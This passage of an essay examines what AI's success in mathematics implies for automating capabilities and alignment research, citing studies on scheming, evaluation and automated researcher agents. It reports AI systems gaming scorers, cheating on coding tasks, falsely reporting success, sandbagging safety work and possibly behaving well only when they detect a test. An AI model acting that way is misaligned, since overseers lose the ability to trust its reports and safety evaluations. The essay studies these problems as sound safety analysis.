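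Finally, the search for a proof needs to succeed only once. In its August work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and they did no harm except to use up computing power. The search for a better training method is similar, because a company that finds one can use it in every later model. But running a large project also takes many decisions that all have to be right. If a system makes 100 such decisions and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. People and other AI systems can catch some of the mistakes, provided that the mistakes show up before they do serious damage.

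### Which tasks the record informs most

The success in mathematics is most informative about research tasks with a fast, cheap test that closely matches the real goal. It also helps if someone has already defined the problem and failed attempts do no damage. Capabilities research includes tasks across the whole range:

| Task | Time to test an idea | How well the test matches the goal |
|---|---|---|
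| Making existing training code faster | Minutes | Closely, if the results stay the same |
| Choosing data for a small model | Hours or days | Well for that model, less well for larger ones |
| Inventing a training method for the largest models | Weeks | Well, but only at full scale |
| Deciding which line of research to pursue | Months or years | Poorly |

These times are approximate, and a company could shorten some of them by finding better small-scale tests. The third task would then be more like the second, and the mathematics record would be more relevant to it.

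A forecaster can give the record partial weight. With a constant chance per month, the 28-month median in Kokotajlo's August forecast implies a 23% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027. If the experts' error on IMO gold carried over completely, that chance would be 50%. A forecaster who thinks the error is as likely as not to carry over would put the chance at about 36%. But a superhuman researcher has to be good at every task in the table, including the two that least resemble theorem proving, so a lower weight is easier to defend. A weight of 20% gives a chance of about 28%.

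## What the record implies for automating alignment research

A program can score the results of some alignment research, and AI's success in mathematics is a reason to expect that this part will be automated quickly. But for some of the field's most important questions, the only decisive test would be to give a possibly dangerous system real power.

### Sorting the work by how people can check it

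The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Alignment research includes all three of his categories:

- In "number go up" research, the question is whether a score improved. One such task is to train a small model to lie less under pressure, as measured by a benchmark for deception.
- In normal science, people run experiments but have to interpret them. A researcher might claim that a certain pattern of activity inside a model represents the Portuguese language. One test is to strengthen the pattern and see whether the model starts writing Portuguese.
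- In conceptual research, people have to rely on argument because neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question in time. An example is whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it controls money, computers and other AI systems.

Researchers could test how a model behaves with power by simulating that power, but the model might recognize the simulation and behave well for that reason. If they gave it real power, they would find out too late. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one on conceptual questions, where experts often disagree indefinitely. Some questions become easier to test. For instance, researchers could once only theorize about deceptive models but can now run experiments on them.

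The categories also depend on one another. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually design the benchmarks too. An AI that improves a model's score on a deception benchmark has made the model more honest only if the benchmark measures deception well.

### What would replace the proof checker

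Volunteers accepted the 17-million-line Riemann proof before anyone had read it, because small trusted programs had checked every step. Suppose an AI system wrote an equally long argument that its successor was safe to release. To check it the same way, a program would need a precise statement of the conclusion and fixed rules for deciding whether each step follows. But the argument would contain steps that no known rule can check, such as "the model was honest in 10,000 test conversations, so it will probably be honest with users".

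A proof checker can also check a proof one step at a time, because a chain of valid steps is itself valid. Pieces of evidence are harder to combine. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10 to 1, so the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

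Suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing, the probability of scheming is about 5% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5). Even if every paper reported its experiment correctly, that is about fifty times the 0.1% probability we would get if the theory were certain to be right.

One possible substitute for a checker is to divide the argument into claims small enough for people to judge. Another is to have two AI systems debate it, so that a person judges only the step the systems disagree about. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think such methods could help, but that some of the small claims would still need difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately deceptive small model reveals about a much larger one. They also think existing methods have no good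 way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

People can also evaluate the process that produced an argument. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. Nobody needed to trust Claude to accept the Riemann proof, but a reader of a long safety argument would have to trust its author to some extent. Whether an AI author deserves that trust is a question for alignment research.

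### Formal guarantees

Some researchers hope to describe an AI system and its surroundings mathematically, state a property that makes the system safe, and have a program check a proof that the system has this property. The record in mathematics makes one part of this plan, writing the formal proofs, more realistic. This used to take a huge amount of labor, and the Kepler project took eleven years, but AI can now write millions of lines of formal proof in weeks.

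The difficulty is choosing which property to prove. Suppose a tiny neural network sets the speed of a robot arm from a sensor reading x, using the formula 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). A program can prove that the speed never exceeds 4 for readings from 0 to 3. Up to x = 1 the formula gives 2x, which is at most 2, and after that it gives x + 1, which is at most 4. But this does not prove that a speed of 4 is safe for a person standing next to the arm, or that the reading will never exceed 3, and a reading of 5 would give a speed of 6.

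This is the same problem as the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this model will not deceive people", because deception depends on what people believe and on what counts as misleading them. Researchers could instead prove a list of narrower properties, but someone would have to judge whether the list was complete. Formal methods look more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that blocks the model's internet access, because engineers can state exactly what that software must do.

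### Is judging the work easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made an influential case for automating the field in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. He argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For example, people can compare two phones without being able to build one. If the same is true of alignment research, people can let AI produce the research and spend their own time evaluating it.

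Leike's evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large AI conference where two committees had reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The NeurIPS committees could also have agreed because they shared a blind spot.

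Leike named some exceptions. For example, if a programmer may have hidden a flaw in code that is too risky to run, rewriting the code can be easier than finding the flaw. But he pointed out that if people could not evaluate alignment research, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who found a solution could not convince the others.

*Note on something from the superalignment section*, a response to a later version of this argument, objects that people tend to remember the times they correctly rejected a terrible paper. A company that relies on AI-written safety research has to distinguish correct papers from good-looking ones with serious mistakes, as well as reject the terrible ones.

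Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce many papers of the second sort, even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything. Suppose that 100 of an AI's papers contain errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training the AI on the reviewers' judgments could eliminate those 80 and leave the 20 in which reviewers find nothing wrong. The AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

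Other sciences recover from mistakes like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through a medium called the ether, then abandoned the idea when experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, it may release the system before anyone discovers the error. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with capabilities research, where people can usually repeat a failed training run.

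Models already mislead people about ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their results and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. These cases show that models trained to be honest still misreport their work, as the models in Epoch AI's test did. People caught these cases, so they are not evidence that reviewers would miss similar behavior in research.

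Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He would begin with experimental work and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent physics results out of a model's training data, then test whether people who don't know the field can use the model to reach the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose very similar experiments. A method that works on physics questions with known answers may still fail on alignment questions, where the answers aren't known.

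By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever, but he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks with no clear measure of success, and had made little progress. He still thought an AI would be enough if it was as good as people at alignment research and they had reason to trust it, because they could understand its work. A reader replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all make the same ones.

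*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by another alignment researcher, argues that current models are not aligned well enough to take over alignment research, citing dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure).

### What AI agents have done so far

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the first of two large experiments on alignment tasks with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with perfect training data, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

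Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, though another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

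The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to find the correct one. On coding problems, they ran programs they were supposed to judge without running. Lean's kernel is much harder to exploit in this way.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and privacy violations, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Five agents at a time, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods for small models and tested them on several benchmarks. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third got zero. This made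 it harder to succeed by exploiting one badly designed test.

The best methods improved all ten behaviors, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six human researchers averaged 20%, according to Anthropic. Comparing averages understates how well people did, since the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

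Cost is a clearer advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost roughly $960, not counting the computing power for training. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is the most relevant to the future because a weaker model improved the behavior of a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same type of audit that measured its success, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through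 extensive further training.

Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, but Chen and colleagues had already chosen their benchmarks. The two results are consistent if agents need little help to improve a score but still need people to decide what the score should measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that agents were poor at locating where other agents had cheated, a skill they would need to check one another's work.

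Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is harder to score. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a tool that splits a model's activity into 131,072 features and asked them to find the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese. A good feature should be active in Portuguese text but inactive in English text about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on this test, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts.

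Tan and colleagues then strengthened each feature and measured how much more of the concept appeared in the model's writing. The best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75, which correspond to increases of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on the underlying four-point scale. The agents had found features that accompany a concept but often do little to produce it. But the agents could not test the effect of strengthening a feature before submitting it, and some of the experts' features came from public collections of features known to work. The gap may therefore reflect the rules of the test as much as the agents' ability.

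The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for examining a model's internal activity do not clearly help agents that study models. Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one is unreliable because the agent may have memorized the published one, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes.

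Low scores can also be deliberate. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model sandbagging, or intentionally underperforming, on safety research tasks. Sandbagging by a theorem prover would only delay a proof, but an automated alignment researcher that sandbagged could leave people thinking that a safety problem was harder than it was, or that a weak safeguard was the best available.

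### Which research AI may automate first

Suppose someone at the end of 2026 expects AI to take over both scored and conceptual alignment research in six years. If their forecasts for checkable work are three times too long, as some forecasts for mathematics were, AI will take over scored research in two years. The record gives no similar reason to move the date for conceptual research, so the two dates would be four years apart.

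Capabilities research could also speed up during that gap. Bowkis and colleagues point out that progress in capabilities is generally easy to measure, while alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities for a similar reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes, but some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. AI could therefore automate most capabilities research before it can reliably judge whether the resulting systems are safe.

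The main reply is that alignment and capabilities research share most of their daily engineering, such as writing code, training models, running tests and reading the results. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating experimental alignment research takes nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models that, with some supervision, can already write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike estimates that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions requiring research taste.

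How much automating engineering speeds up alignment research depends on how much of the work is judgment. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 for judgment and 90 for engineering. If AI makes the engineering 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 hours, about a seventh of the original time. If judgment takes 40 of the 100 hours, the project takes 43 hours and goes only 2.3 times as fast. Capabilities researchers would get the same help with engineering and could also replace some of their judgment with automated tests. Alignment research could therefore become several times faster and still fall behind capabilities research.

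Carlsmith gives another reason for optimism. Companies want AI that can do science, design products and plan a business, and the results of all three are hard to evaluate. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem, and alignment researchers could use the solution. But he warns that companies might focus on capabilities research first and solve the evaluation problem only after they have built much more powerful systems.

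People can partly influence which parts of alignment research are automated first. Cotton-Barratt expects experimental alignment research to be automated without special effort, so he would put more work into deciding what the experiments should measure. frmsaul proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks for AI companies to compete on, which could include finding hidden flaws in models and making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. But frmsaul accepts that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.
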